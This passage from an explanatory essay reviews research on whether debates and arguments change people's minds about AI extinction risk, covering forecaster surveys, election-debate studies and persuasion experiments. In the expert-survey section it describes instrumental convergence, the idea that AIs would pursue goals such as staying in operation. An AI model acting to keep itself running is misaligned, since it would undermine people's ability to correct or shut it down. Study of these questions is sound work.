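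Besides extinction, that last question covered outcomes such as a large fall in population or human wellbeing. The figures for 2100 use a very strict definition, under which a catastrophe short of extinction counted only if it kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over a large and prosperous population would not have counted, although many safety advocates would call it doom.

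These forecasts reflected the divide that Scott Alexander's panel had described. The concerned group trusted theoretical arguments more, while the sceptics expected slow change. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first.

Readers of the institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about what this difference means. One thought it followed from the positions themselves, since someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while someone who expects a break with it has to supply a theory. Another accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records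 was probably not good enough. This is a serious point, but the forecasters earned those records on short-term questions, so the records may be weak evidence of how well they can judge an event with no precedent.

Participants also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people assume that peers they trust would change their minds only for a good reason. The finding suggests that a debater could shift a whole community by persuading a few of its respected members, while defeating an outsider might not change anyone's mind.

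The exchange is strong evidence that argument alone changes little among committed people. It is also evidence against reinforcement, because the two groups did not move further apart during weeks of disagreement. But there were only 22 participants, and they had agreed to cooperate, which Verdon's and Leahy's followers had not. We can learn almost nothing about newcomers from the exchange, because none took part.

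Scientists who work with their rivals report more changes in belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* studied researchers who had run joint projects with people they disagreed with. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers. These scientists could collect data that bore directly on their dispute, which nobody can yet do for a catastrophe that might happen in 2080.

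Sceptics may be shifting their views as evidence about AI accumulates. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reports that in a survey by the same institute in May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 2.4% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, higher than in earlier rounds. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.12% from 2023, which was for a far worse catastrophe, but the rise since earlier rounds is consistent with what the sceptics had said would persuade them.

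People with very different P(doom) estimates also sometimes agreed about what to do. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. An accelerationist could therefore accept the sceptics' estimates and still lose an argument about policy to a sceptic.

### Televised election debates

Election debates have much larger audiences than debates about AI, and researchers have studied them for decades. The strongest study is Le Pennec and Pons (2023). *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* combines surveys from 62 elections in ten countries. Interviewers spoke to each voter once before the election and again afterwards, so the researchers could see who had voted as they said they would.

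Between 17% and 29% of voters made up their minds in the last two months of the campaign, but debates don't seem to have been responsible for much of this. Le Pennec and Pons looked at 56 televised debates and found that people interviewed just after a debate were no more likely to stick to their stated choice than people interviewed just before it. They followed individuals, so their measure included changes that cancel out in the overall vote shares.

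This finding is evidence against the idea that a good performance changes many votes. Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election eight weeks after most of CNN's debate viewers judged her the better debater. But the finding doesn't support reinforcement particularly well either. If debates had firmly settled wavering supporters behind their own candidates, more people should have stuck to their choices afterwards. Voters in these elections were also already familiar with most of the candidates before the debates, so there were few newcomers to persuade.

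Debates seem to matter more when voters know less. For *Debates* (2020), Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster arranged public screenings of debates between parliamentary candidates in randomly chosen places in Sierra Leone. The screenings increased people's political knowledge and the vote for the candidates who had performed best. This fits the idea that debates change newcomers' minds, and the study had a control group, which the Harvard survey lacked.

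*The Moderating Effect of Debates on Political Attitudes* (Brierley, Kramon and Ofosu, 2020) describes an experiment in Ghana in which watching a debate affected partisans most, making them more favourable to the other party's candidates. Policy information seemed to be the main reason. In a later survey, the effect had lasted in communities where both parties were competitive but had faded where one party dominated.

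If AI debates work in the same way, an e/acc supporter who listened to all of Leahy's case might think better of it at first, then return to their earlier opinion after a week among other e/acc supporters on X. The comparison isn't exact, because Ghanaian voters were judging candidates and not a theory about machines. But the Ghanaian result shows that debates don't always harden partisans' views, and that the people they spend time with afterwards can influence them as much as what they heard.

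### Experiments with arguments

Researchers can also test the arguments without staging a debate. In the largest such test on AI risk, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 people across three experiments to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described harm it was already doing or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

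Random assignment makes this better evidence of persuasion than anything measured at a debate. It shows that even very brief messages about extinction from AI get a response from ordinary people, most of whom had probably never watched an argument about it. It also counts against Mitchell's complaint at the Munk Debate that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. But a headline is much easier to absorb than two hours of argument, and no opponent was there to dispute it. The participants also answered soon after reading, so their concern may not have lasted.

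Experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts before and after they read arguments for AI safety. Their views shifted slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, even though many of them were new to the arguments. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation.

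However, 78% of the experts already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which left limited room for change. The experts also fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Someone who has spent years building AI can have a firm view on that question without knowing any of the safety literature. The hypothesis about newcomers may therefore be incomplete, because unfamiliarity with the arguments may not be enough to make people open to changing their minds. The people who moved most at Harvard had known little about AI risk, and most of them probably had no professional opinion about AI to defend.

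*Just the Facts* (2026) offers a comparison on a different subject, using conversations between an AI model and people who believed a conspiracy theory. When the model simply provided relevant facts and counterarguments, without instructions to persuade, belief fell by an average of 11.6 points. That is a little over half a standard deviation, a large effect for one conversation. When the model told people it would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points. Only a model instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did much worse.

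These were committed believers, so the result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the reinforcement hypothesis. It suggests that people can give up a belief they care about if someone answers their particular reasons with facts. Shapira tries something similar when he asks guests which step of the argument they reject. But conspiracy theories are usually about past events, so there are records to check. A safety advocate has few facts about superintelligence and must rely partly on theory, which the sceptics in the 2023 exchange distrusted.

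People may also concede more easily to a machine than to a person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports an experiment in which people debated online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave their opinions before and after. Participants who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view than those who thought it was human. Perhaps conceding to a machine hurts people's pride less, or perhaps people who were losing decided that their opponent must be an AI. The researchers could not tell whether the belief or the change in opinion came first. If pride explains the result, guests on Doom Debates have more reason not to concede than these participants did, because they would be conceding to a named opponent in front of his audience.
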